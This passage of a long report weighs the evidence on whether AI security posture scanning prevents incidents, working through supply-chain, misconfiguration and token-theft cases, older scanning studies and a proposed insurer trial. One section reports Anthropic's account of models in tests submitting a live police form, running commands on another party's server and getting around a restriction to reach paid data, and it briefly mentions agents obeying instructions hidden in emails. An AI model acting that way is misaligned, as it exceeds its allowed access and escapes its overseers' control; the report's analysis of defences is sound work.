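The answer to the last three questions is clearly "yes" only for the Ray clusters. Even there, it is unclear what a new tool would have added. The public catalogue of software flaws had listed the weakness since 2023, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, and BeyondMachines notes that Ray's developer, Anyscale, offered a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. An owner whose cluster was still exposed in November 2025 may not have known about the cluster, may never have checked it, or may have known it was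 exposed and not fixed it. AI-SPM would help in the first two cases but do little in the third, and no published account shows how many owners were in each.

The Ray flaw also shows how a scanner can miss a weakness that is easy to see. Anyscale disputes the flaw because it designed Ray for closed networks and considers it normal for Ray to run any job it receives. There was no update to install, so a scanner that compares version numbers with a list of missing updates could have passed an open cluster as up to date. A scanner that tried to reach the control page from outside would have found the cluster. Wiz reports that the attackers looked for victims in much the same way, by sending test jobs and waiting for a response.

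### What counts as harm in the DeepSeek case

DeepSeek's open database was an exposure regardless of who read its logs, and nobody has shown that anyone other than Wiz's researchers did. It was also an incident if the researchers' own access counts as one, or if someone malicious had found the database earlier.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI events reported in the news. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that exposing users' data is itself a harm. This definition is reasonable for tracking privacy problems, but it makes scanning look effective almost automatically, because closing any exposure counts as ending an incident, even if no attacker would have exploited it.

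The logs also don't show how long DeepSeek had to react. The oldest entries were from 6 January, but an engineer could have opened the database to the internet weeks later. If it was open for only two days, a daily scan would have found it, but a monthly one probably would not have.

### Drift: a known tool with a stolen key

A scan of a customer's Salesforce account could have listed Drift, the data its token could access, and perhaps the date of its last use, but it could not have shown that a thief had a copy of the token. SecurityWeek notes that the attackers did not exploit any vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform, so the customer had no flaw to find there.

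Some ordinary clean-up would still have helped. A company that had stopped using Drift could have deleted the connection, which would have made the stolen token useless. A company that still used it could have limited which records Drift could read, or moved the access keys out of its customer records. Replacing the token in July might also have worked, if the intruders had already copied the old one and couldn't get the new one. But a sales chat agent needs to read some customer data, and a thief with its token could read the same data. A scanner would not have reported that access as a problem, because the company had good reason to grant it.

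Google published its account eight days after the main thefts ended, too late for customers to prevent them. Salesloft had more time to detect the intruders, who had been in its development platform since March. Detecting them there would have required ordinary monitoring of software development systems, because only the stolen tokens had much connection to AI.

### A trusted package that turns malicious

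The line that copied emails did not exist in postmark-mcp before 17 September 2025, so a company that thoroughly reviewed version 1.0.15 would have correctly found harmless code and approved the package. Many companies would then have let it update automatically.

A weaker signal was that the npm package did not come from Postmark, which a tool that compared publishers with an approved list could have reported from the first version. But many useful packages come from volunteers with no connection to the service they support. A security team that received this finding for dozens of packages would have had no particular reason to start with postmark-mcp.

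Koi, the security company that discovered the change, describes many thousands of stolen emails, but the actual number is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, presumably including automated downloads and downloads of the harmless versions. The Stack reports 1,500 a week. A download doesn't show that anyone sent email with the package.

Scanning could have limited the damage once others knew about the change. A public list of malicious packages added postmark-mcp on 26 September (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025)), nine days after the date The Stack gives for the change. If the retailer's assistant sent 500 emails a day through the package, about 4,500 copies would have gone to the publisher before a scanner that relied on this list could flag it. A daily scan and a quick response might have kept the total to 5,000, whereas without scanning the copying could have continued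 for as long as the publisher's email address worked.

LiteLLM was a harder case for reviewers because the publisher was genuine, but an attacker had its publishing key. The attack was also much faster. For the first 69 minutes, no list of bad versions could have included these two, and a company whose software installed the latest version at 11:00 would have had its keys stolen before anybody knew there was a problem. A tool that inspected each new package before installation might have noticed the malicious code, which Willison describes as disguised by encoding, but nobody has published a test of whether any did.

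Fixing the versions of software components, an ordinary setting, protected some LiteLLM users. LiteLLM also distributes a ready-made image of its software in which every component's version is fixed. Users of that image were unaffected, according to the company's statement as reproduced in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from METU, a Turkish university. An AI-SPM tool can check whether a company's own projects fix their versions in the same way. However, projects with fixed versions don't receive security updates until somebody installs them.

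LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran every time it built its software, after tampering with the scanner. Scanners often run in the same environment as a company's most valuable keys. An AI-SPM tool also adds risk, because a compromise of its supplier could expose every system the tool is connected to. Most of these tools need only read access, which limits what an attacker could change, but a complete list of a company's AI assets and their weaknesses would still be valuable to an attacker.

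### Searching for affected systems

After the LiteLLM attack, every company that used Python for AI needed to know whether any of its machines had installed version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, posted the two version numbers to a public security mailing list the same day. A company with an inventory of the packages and versions on each machine could use that notice to find the affected machines in minutes. Trend Micro advised anyone affected to assume the attackers had their keys and to replace them immediately, so finding those machines sooner would give the attackers less time to use the keys.

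The inventory has to record past installations as well as current ones. Suppose a data scientist at the retailer installed version 1.82.8 at 11:15 and updated to a clean version the following week. An inventory that stores only the current state would show nothing wrong, although the keys had been stolen. The inventory also has to include the temporary machines that many companies create to build and test software and then delete. Victims may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other packages can install it as a component.

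Companies without an AI-SPM tool could also search for the two affected versions. By 25 March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) included scripts from volunteers that looked for them in the records of common build systems. An inventory would therefore replace a day or two of running scripts with a quick lookup, and find any machines the scripts would miss. No published account measures either benefit for this attack.

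### Visibility first or blocking first

Security companies disagree about whether a company with limited money should start with visibility, which means finding its AI assets and correcting their settings, or with runtime blocking.

After the DeepSeek discovery, Wiz argued that the real dangers in AI often come from basic mistakes such as open databases, and that security teams need to know which tools and models their engineers use. Starting with visibility is also practical, because a company can't attach a blocking tool to a cluster it doesn't know about, and correcting a setting once is usually cheaper than monitoring every action of a system indefinitely.

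The argument for blocking starts with systems that have no incorrect setting to fix. Koi complained that agents use MCP servers with "No sandbox. No containment.", so an agent with permission to send email will pass every message to a malicious server. Koi's co-founder also told ITPro that these servers "don't appear in any asset inventory", which is an argument for visibility, but the claim is too sweeping now that several products read agents' settings files and list the servers in them.

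Anthropic responded to its incidents mainly by restricting what its models could do. According to Bot Mutiny, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, built software to stop unintended actions, and began moving its agents to more tightly contained systems. Anthropic would have learned very little from an inventory, because it knew about every model involved and had set up the tests itself.

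At first, the incidents divide fairly clearly into those that support the case for visibility and those that support the case for blocking. The open database, the open cluster and the test environment with an unintended internet connection support visibility, because the weakness existed before any harm and one change of settings would have removed it. The police tip and postmark-mcp support blocking. Oligo Security sells software that protects programs while they run, yet the attack it documented is one of the best examples in favour of visibility.

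Blocking these attacks would have been harder than this division suggests. The malicious line in postmark-mcp ran inside the MCP server, after the agent had handed over an ordinary email. A guard that checked only the agent's requests would have found the right recipient and the right text. Catching the hidden copy would have required checking what the server sent on to Postmark and recognizing that the extra address didn't belong there. In the Drift thefts, the attackers used valid tokens to contact Salesforce directly, so their traffic would have bypassed any blocking software on a customer's computers or network. A limit on bulk exports inside Salesforce might have slowed them.

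To stop the police tip, a guard would have had to tell a sensitive form from a harmless one while the model was doing roughly what its instructions asked. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic's new software blocked every case in the company's October report when the company tested it. The designers already knew those cases, so the result, like Agent Detector's, is a weak guide to how the software would handle new ones. The other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) include running commands on somebody else's server and getting around a restriction to reach data that normally required a fee.

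Some of the best fixes involve both runtime blocking and posture management. For example, a rule that no test may submit a form on a live website works by blocking actions at runtime, but a posture tool can check whether the rule is switched on. The same is true of a limit on exports or a closed network around a test environment. A company needs both kinds of tool because it has to find the agents that lack such limits and then add them. Which to buy first depends mostly on what the company is missing. If a retailer doesn't know which teams run agents, it would gain more from discovery. If it knows about all three of its agents but lets one issue refunds based on customers' emails, a limit on refunds would help more than another scan.

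### How the published cases mislead

Incidents become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Wiz examined DeepSeek because DeepSeek was famous, and the same open database at an unknown company might never have made the news. Three of the seven cases became known through security companies with products to sell. Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing its test records and chose to publish them, but, as Rijo points out, its October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of tests in which they occurred. Seven cases with different causes can't show what proportion of AI incidents a scan would have prevented. Even IBM's survey, in which about a quarter of organisations with an AI breach reported a cloud misconfiguration, is a better guide to that.

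The selection of cases probably distorts the picture of scanning in both directions. FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM attack because the malicious code crashed a computer, and Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed a better-written version. Scanners are also likely to miss attacks that nobody notices, so the absence of these attacks from case reports makes scanning look more useful than it is. Case reports also leave out scanning's successes, because when a company's own scanner finds an open database and somebody closes it the same afternoon, there is no incident to report.

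Hindsight also makes a project that automatically installed the latest version of LiteLLM look careless, because we now know that the package turned malicious. Suppose the retailer's projects used 400 packages this way on 23 March 2026. A scanner could have reported all 400, but nothing in the scan would have singled out LiteLLM as the one about to become dangerous. A team that reviewed ten packages a day in random order would have had a one in 40 chance of reaching it before the attack the next morning. The table's "yes" for automatic updates is correct, but it would have been equally correct for the 399 packages that caused no trouble.

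A fairer test would hide the outcome from the people who judge the case. Researchers could take records of companies' systems from the day before an incident, mix them with records from similar companies that had no incident, and ask security staff which findings they would fix first. If, more often than chance would predict, the staff chose the weakness that attackers later used, the scan would have given useful warning. Few companies would hand over such records after a breach, although an insurer might be able to require them.

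## Evidence from older kinds of continuous scanning

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare AI incidents at companies with and without AI-SPM. The closest published comparison concerns excessive access, one of the weaknesses these tools look for. It comes from a poll of over 200 US security leaders by Teleport, which sells access management software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports a 76% incident rate at organisations whose AI systems had too much access, compared with 17% at those that limited AI systems to the access they needed.

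The 76% probably includes incidents that people only suspected. In the same poll, 35% of respondents confirmed an AI incident and another 24% suspected one, or 59% in total. Separately, 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. If those 70% are the group with the 76% rate, and the other 30% are the group with the 17% rate, the overall rate is

$$0.70 \times 76\% + 0.30 \times 17\% \approx 58\%$$

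This is close to the 59% and far from the 35%. The comparison also has the same weaknesses as IBM's figures on access controls. Companies may judge their AI's access more harshly after an incident, and there is no evidence that scanning leads them to reduce that access.

According to InfoQ (2026), the organisations in Teleport's poll most confident about their AI had more than twice the incident rate of the less confident ones, and Teleport doesn't explain why. Confident organisations may use more AI, or they may monitor it better and notice more incidents. A simple comparison of companies with and without AI-SPM would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

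Another vendor, Proofpoint, reported that half of organisations had experienced AI incidents despite having AI security controls (CIO Influence's *Proofpoint Research Reveals Half of Global Organizations Experienced AI Incidents*). The rate might have been higher without the controls, so this doesn't show that they failed to help.

Researchers might also struggle to find two clearly different groups to compare. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with AI-specific products. A company without AI-SPM may therefore still scan its cloud settings and update its servers, so a comparison would measure only what the AI-specific checks add.

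### What 18 studies found about older security measures

Older kinds of scanning have a longer record. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a meta-review in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, covers 18 studies of how security measures relate to incidents, 11 from industry and seven from universities. It included only studies that covered real systems facing real attackers and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. The tests of Agent Detector and the model file scanners would not have met these criteria.

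The strongest predictor of incidents was the *attack surface*, which is every point where an attacker could try to get in. The largest effect comes from a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh, in which organisations that used "hardening techniques", such as closing unneeded network ports, were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The next highest figure was 2.92, for controls on accounts with extensive rights. Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, calculated these figures by matching claims with organisations' answers to a self-assessment questionnaire.

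The speed of patching, or installing security updates, came second. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely.

Even a genuine risk factor may leave a scanner little to gain. Suppose one customer in five has an unresolved critical vulnerability, and the vulnerability itself causes the whole 33% difference. If every such customer fixed it, the insurer's claims would fall by only about 6%:

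$$1 - \frac{1}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 1.33} \approx 6\%$$

The evidence on monitoring is thinner. The reviewers found only questionnaire studies, because researchers usually can't tell from outside whether a company monitors its systems. In Marsh's 2023 results, monitoring employees' computers ranked third, with a figure of 2.23, and logging and monitoring ranked fourth. Systems that detect intruders ranked in the middle. The reviewers conclude that monitoring matters, but less than hardening and patching, and that the evidence doesn't support any particular type, "let alone a specific product".

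Much of this monitoring looks for attacks in progress, while AI-SPM mainly looks for weaknesses. AI-SPM's closest older equivalent is scanning for ports to close and servers to update. But the best results in the review are for closing the ports and installing the updates, rather than for having a scanner.

### Why careful companies may have fewer incidents anyway

The reviewers warn that few of the 18 studies could show cause and effect. Most compared organisations that had a security measure with organisations that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

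For example, one study found that, among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication (MFA, which requires a second proof of identity at login) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't restore locked files, so a more likely explanation is that organisations with MFA tend to have better security departments, which are also better at recovering from attacks.

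A newer Marsh study (2025) similarly found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. A rehearsal might expose weaknesses that somebody then fixes, but its main purpose is to limit the damage after attackers get in. The 13% may therefore partly reflect how careful these organisations are in general. Musselwhite (2025), in *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*, reports that response planning ranked fourth among the measures, behind detection on employees' computers and behind logging and monitoring.

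Company size can distort comparisons too. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Tens of security measurements explained only another 3%. Large companies probably have more AI systems and are more likely to buy AI-SPM, so a comparison that ignored size could make a useful product look harmful.

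Comparisons of individual products are especially vulnerable to these problems. Upfort, which sells email security, describes an insurer's study of more than 20,000 policyholders. Users of its product made 19% fewer claims than non-users, and none of their claims involved ransomware. But the policyholders chose whether to use the product, so the users may already have been more careful. The absence of ransomware claims can also be weak evidence if the group is small. If one company in 300 normally made a ransomware claim each year, and 500 companies used a product that had no effect, there would still be a 19% chance that none of them made a ransomware claim that year.

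*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers' security requirements reduce losses. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios (claims and related costs as a share of premiums) averaged 29% below the market over eight years. The paper argues that accurate pricing can't explain such a wide gap. However, ranking insurers by loss ratio also selects those that were lucky or turned away risky customers. The paper acknowledges that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security.

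How a company uses a security measure may matter more than whether it has one. Microsoft found that MFA reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's 2023 study of 11 measures, MFA had the weakest association with fewer claims. The reviewers suggest that MFA loses some of its benefit when organisations introduce it unevenly. Marsh also stresses full deployment and proper configuration in its newer study, according to Beard (2025), *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls*. AI-SPM could lose some of its benefit in the same way if a company connects only half of its cloud accounts.

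### What owners do when they learn of a problem

*Calcium Vulnerability Scanner (CVS)* (2019) states that scanning does not improve security unless somebody fixes the flaws it finds. Trials of security notifications help to separate the effect of finding flaws from that of fixing them. In these trials, researchers find a problem on many systems, warn some of the owners, and compare how many in each group fix it.

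In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues studied German websites that attackers had altered to redirect visitors to sites such as fake pharmacies. They notified 581 owners and left 205 others uninformed as a control group. Eight weeks later, 58% of the notified owners' websites were still compromised, despite two notices.

The notices had some effect. Among 467 websites whose repairs the researchers could date, the average time to repair was about 40 days with a notice and 52 days without. Both averages are too low, because the researchers stopped observing after 56 days, when many sites still had the problem. Whether the notice came from a university, the hosting company or the government's cybersecurity office made no significant difference. In follow-up calls, many owners said they had never noticed the message or had taken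 it for spam.

Repair rates in earlier trials varied widely. Hennig and colleagues cite rates of 17% for a flaw in WordPress sites and 24% for publicly accessible code repositories. In another trial, 90% of owners replaced a security certificate that browsers would soon reject, but notifying them made no significant difference. The deadline was well known, and ignoring it would have caused visible problems. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports that letters worked better than emails in a randomised trial of 1,359 German website operators whose sites were leaking information, in some cases entire databases.

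An AI-SPM finding has an advantage over an email from a stranger, because a manager can insist on a repair.

*Tell me you fixed it* shows most clearly why a control group is needed. It studied internet customers whose servers attackers could use to flood other systems with traffic. Of the customers placed in quarantine, a restricted connection that they could leave by themselves, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received only an email. But over half of the customers who received no notice also fixed it, largely because many of the vulnerable servers were online only temporarily. The email therefore accounts for at most about 26 percentage points of the 76%.

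An AI-SPM dashboard that shows 76% of findings as resolved could be misleading in the same way, because some of the test servers and agents behind those findings would have disappeared even if no one had acted.

### A trial that measured signs of compromise

Most notification trials count repairs. *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, also measured whether attackers appeared to control a company's computers. The researchers randomly divided 1,262 firms in Asia into two equal groups. Between July and November 2017, each firm in one group received up to three emails reporting how much spam and how many fraudulent "phishing" websites came from its network. The emails also ranked the firm against its peers, and a public website displayed the results. The other group received nothing.

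Spam is a useful measure because attackers often send it from computers they have taken over. In one of the two spam databases, spam from notified firms fell by roughly 13% relative to the control group. There was no clear change in the other database or in the two measures of phishing websites.

The 13% result was barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the emails had no effect, four independent measures would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result ($1 - 0.95^4$). The evidence is stronger for firms that were sending spam before the trial, whose spam volume fell by about 35%. Zhuang and colleagues also suggest that firms stopped responding by the third email, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they did, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 21% fall to a 10% rise.

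The trial is some evidence that telling companies about security problems can reduce harm, at least for a few months. However, the emails reported problems that already existed, while an AI-SPM tool mostly reports weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. The public rankings also pressured firms in a way that a private dashboard would not.

### CISA's scanning service

The largest set of figures on continuous scanning comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which scans organisations' internet-facing systems for free and reports the problems it finds. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations, such as hospitals and water suppliers, had enrolled by the end of August 2024. Over two years, their average repair time fell from 60 days to 30. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges*, the average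 number of exploitable services per organisation fell from 12 to about eight. These services are programs, such as remote desktop software, that outsiders can reach and attackers often use to get in.

Both measures concern exposures, so they don't show whether these organisations had fewer incidents. CISA also had no control group. Organisations that never enrolled may have sped up their repairs too, for example because more software now updates itself.

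Enrolment also nearly doubled while CISA was measuring, so the group itself changed. If the original members each kept 12 exploitable services and an equal number of new members joined with four each, the average would fall from 12 to eight without anyone closing a service.

Earlier CISA data avoids this problem by following nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022. In *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, Radesky, Beach and Colombo report that the average number of known exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers have already used somewhere) per organisation fell from 0.58 in April 2022 to 0.30 in June 2023. But the share of organisations with an exposed remote desktop service barely changed, from 9.3% to 9.2%, and the share exposing a common file-sharing service rose from 6.1% to 6.5%.

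Closing a service may interrupt somebody's work, while installing an update usually doesn't. This could explain why the organisations made more progress on known flaws than on exposed services. If so, AI-SPM might lead more teams to update a model server than to remove an agent's access.

Radesky and colleagues also report that newly enrolled organisations reduced their exposure by an average of 20% in their first three months. The scans may have prompted this, but some organisations may have enrolled because they were already planning a clean-up.

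The benefit of faster repairs depends on when attackers arrive. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* describes research by Daniel Woods that attributes around 40–60% of insured incidents to stolen credentials combined with missing MFA. Most of the others involved unpatched flaws that attackers exploited within weeks or a month of publication. Repairing a flaw in 30 days instead of 60 doesn't stop an attacker who exploits it on day 20. A scanner can report that MFA is missing but, as with the Drift tokens, it generally can't detect the theft of credentials.

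Lawrence Pingree, an executive at the security company Dispersive.io, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers who find a company's external systems too hard to breach move on to its suppliers or to deceiving its staff. Incidents may therefore fall by less than exposures do.

### More flaws found, but no fewer exploited

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measured both discoveries of flaws and attacks. It compared these companies with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use the model, and with other large firms before Anthropic widened access in June.

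The companies with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before and fixed reported flaws just as quickly. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two thirds of the earlier 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when the number they exploit stays the same. If a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If it discloses 2,800 and attackers again exploit 14, the share is 0.5%.

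Mosk interprets the results as a benefit to defenders, because they found and fixed more flaws before attackers exploited them. This may prevent later attacks, since attackers might eventually have found some of the same flaws. So far, though, the clearest measured effect is on how many flaws are found and fixed. The study can't show whether customers installed the fixes.

This evidence concerns software makers searching their own code, not companies checking the AI they use. It still gives a reason not to judge a scanner by the share of its findings that attackers exploit. A scanner can lower that share, and so look better, by reporting more harmless findings.

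### Which results carry over to AI assets

The older evidence applies best to AI assets that resemble ordinary servers. An attacker can reach an unprotected model endpoint much as they would any other open service, and closing it removes that route. Like other software, model servers also have known flaws and updates. The cloud misconfigurations in IBM's 2026 survey suggest that these ordinary weaknesses contribute to AI incidents.

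| AI weakness | Closest older evidence | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint or computing cluster open to the internet | Hardening goes with far fewer claims | Well, unless the service has to be public |
| Model server with a known flaw | Faster patching goes with fewer claims | Well, if an update exists |
| Agent with excessive access | Controls on powerful accounts go with fewer claims | Partly, since an agent can also misuse access it needs |
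| Script or test server that exists for a few days | Many vulnerable servers disappear without a notice | Poorly, since it may be gone before anyone acts |
| Agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions | No close equivalent | Poorly |

The 18 studies in the meta-review provide the most evidence about systems visible from the internet, because researchers can measure those without a company's help. The reviewers call this a "searchlight effect" and advise against reading too much into a lack of evidence about other security measures. The studies therefore provide little evidence on scanning agents on employees' laptops or the contents of training data, though such scanning might be useful.

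A scan can show whether outsiders can reach a network port, because the port stays open or closed until somebody changes it. But an AI agent with correct settings might still follow instructions hidden in an email, and a scan can't rule that out in the same way.

Short-lived tools cause a different problem because they may be gone before the company acts on a finding. If an employee's script has access to customer records for two days and the company takes 30 days to act, any leak will already have happened. The company could then list the finding as resolved without having prevented anything. Faster repairs would help only if the company could act within hours, perhaps by automatically blocking the script's access.

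### How to test AI-SPM directly

Cyber insurers are well placed to run a direct test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) notes that insurers are among the few organisations that can see, through claims, how security measures affect outcomes. Insurers may already bundle risk monitoring and alerts with their policies, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body.

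Suppose an insurer recruits 5,600 companies that want AI-SPM but don't have it. It gives the product to a randomly chosen half in January and to the rest a year later. Recruitment should be easier because every company eventually gets the product. During the first year, the product is the only systematic difference between the groups. The insurer could instead switch the product on for a new group every three months and compare companies with and without it in the same period, but that would need a different sample size calculation.

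For the simpler version, let $p_1$ be the yearly incident rate without the product and $p_2$ the rate with it. The number of companies needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If 5% of companies normally have an AI incident each year and the product reduces that by 30%, to 3.5%, the insurer needs about 2,800 companies in each group.

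The 5% may be too high, especially if the trial counts only insurance claims. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's overall cyber claims rate was 1.54% in 2025. Detecting a 30% reduction from that rate would take about 9,500 companies in each group. If only a tenth of those claims involved AI, the trial would need about 96,000 companies in each group, but Coalition's report covers just over 100,000 policyholders in total.

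The trial would also need to be larger if some companies ignored the product's findings. Suppose the incident rate is still 5% but only half of the companies act on the findings, so the average reduction is 15% instead of 30%. The number of companies needed in each group then rises from about 2,800 to 12,300. The insurer should still count the companies that ignored the findings, because leaving them out would bring back the bias towards careful companies.

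A third group could receive the product and an engineer to fix the problems the product finds. If that group had fewer incidents, but the group with only the product did not, the main obstacle would be fixing problems rather than finding them.

As in the laptop trial suggested earlier, the insurer would have to look for incidents the same way in every group, ideally using investigators who didn't know which companies had the product.

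Large attacks on shared software would complicate the analysis. The LiteLLM package was present in about 36% of cloud environments when attackers compromised it, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026). A similar attack during the trial could affect hundreds of companies at once. Those incidents would share a cause, so they would provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate attacks. The insurer could allow for this by recruiting more companies and running the trial for longer.

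It would be cheaper to compare the same companies before and after they adopt AI-SPM. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) makes a similar comparison and reports fewer incidents at 15 organisations after they introduced new security measures. But companies often improve their security after an unusually bad year, when incidents would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

Changes in the number of attacks can also hide a real benefit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Suppose a group of companies with a 5% yearly incident rate switched on AI-SPM that month. If the rise in attacks would otherwise have pushed their rate to 7.5%, and the product prevented 30% of those incidents, their new rate would be 5.25%. A before-and-after comparison would make the product look slightly harmful. Companies randomly assigned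 to wait for the product would have a rate of 7.5% over the same months, so comparing the two groups would show the 30% reduction.
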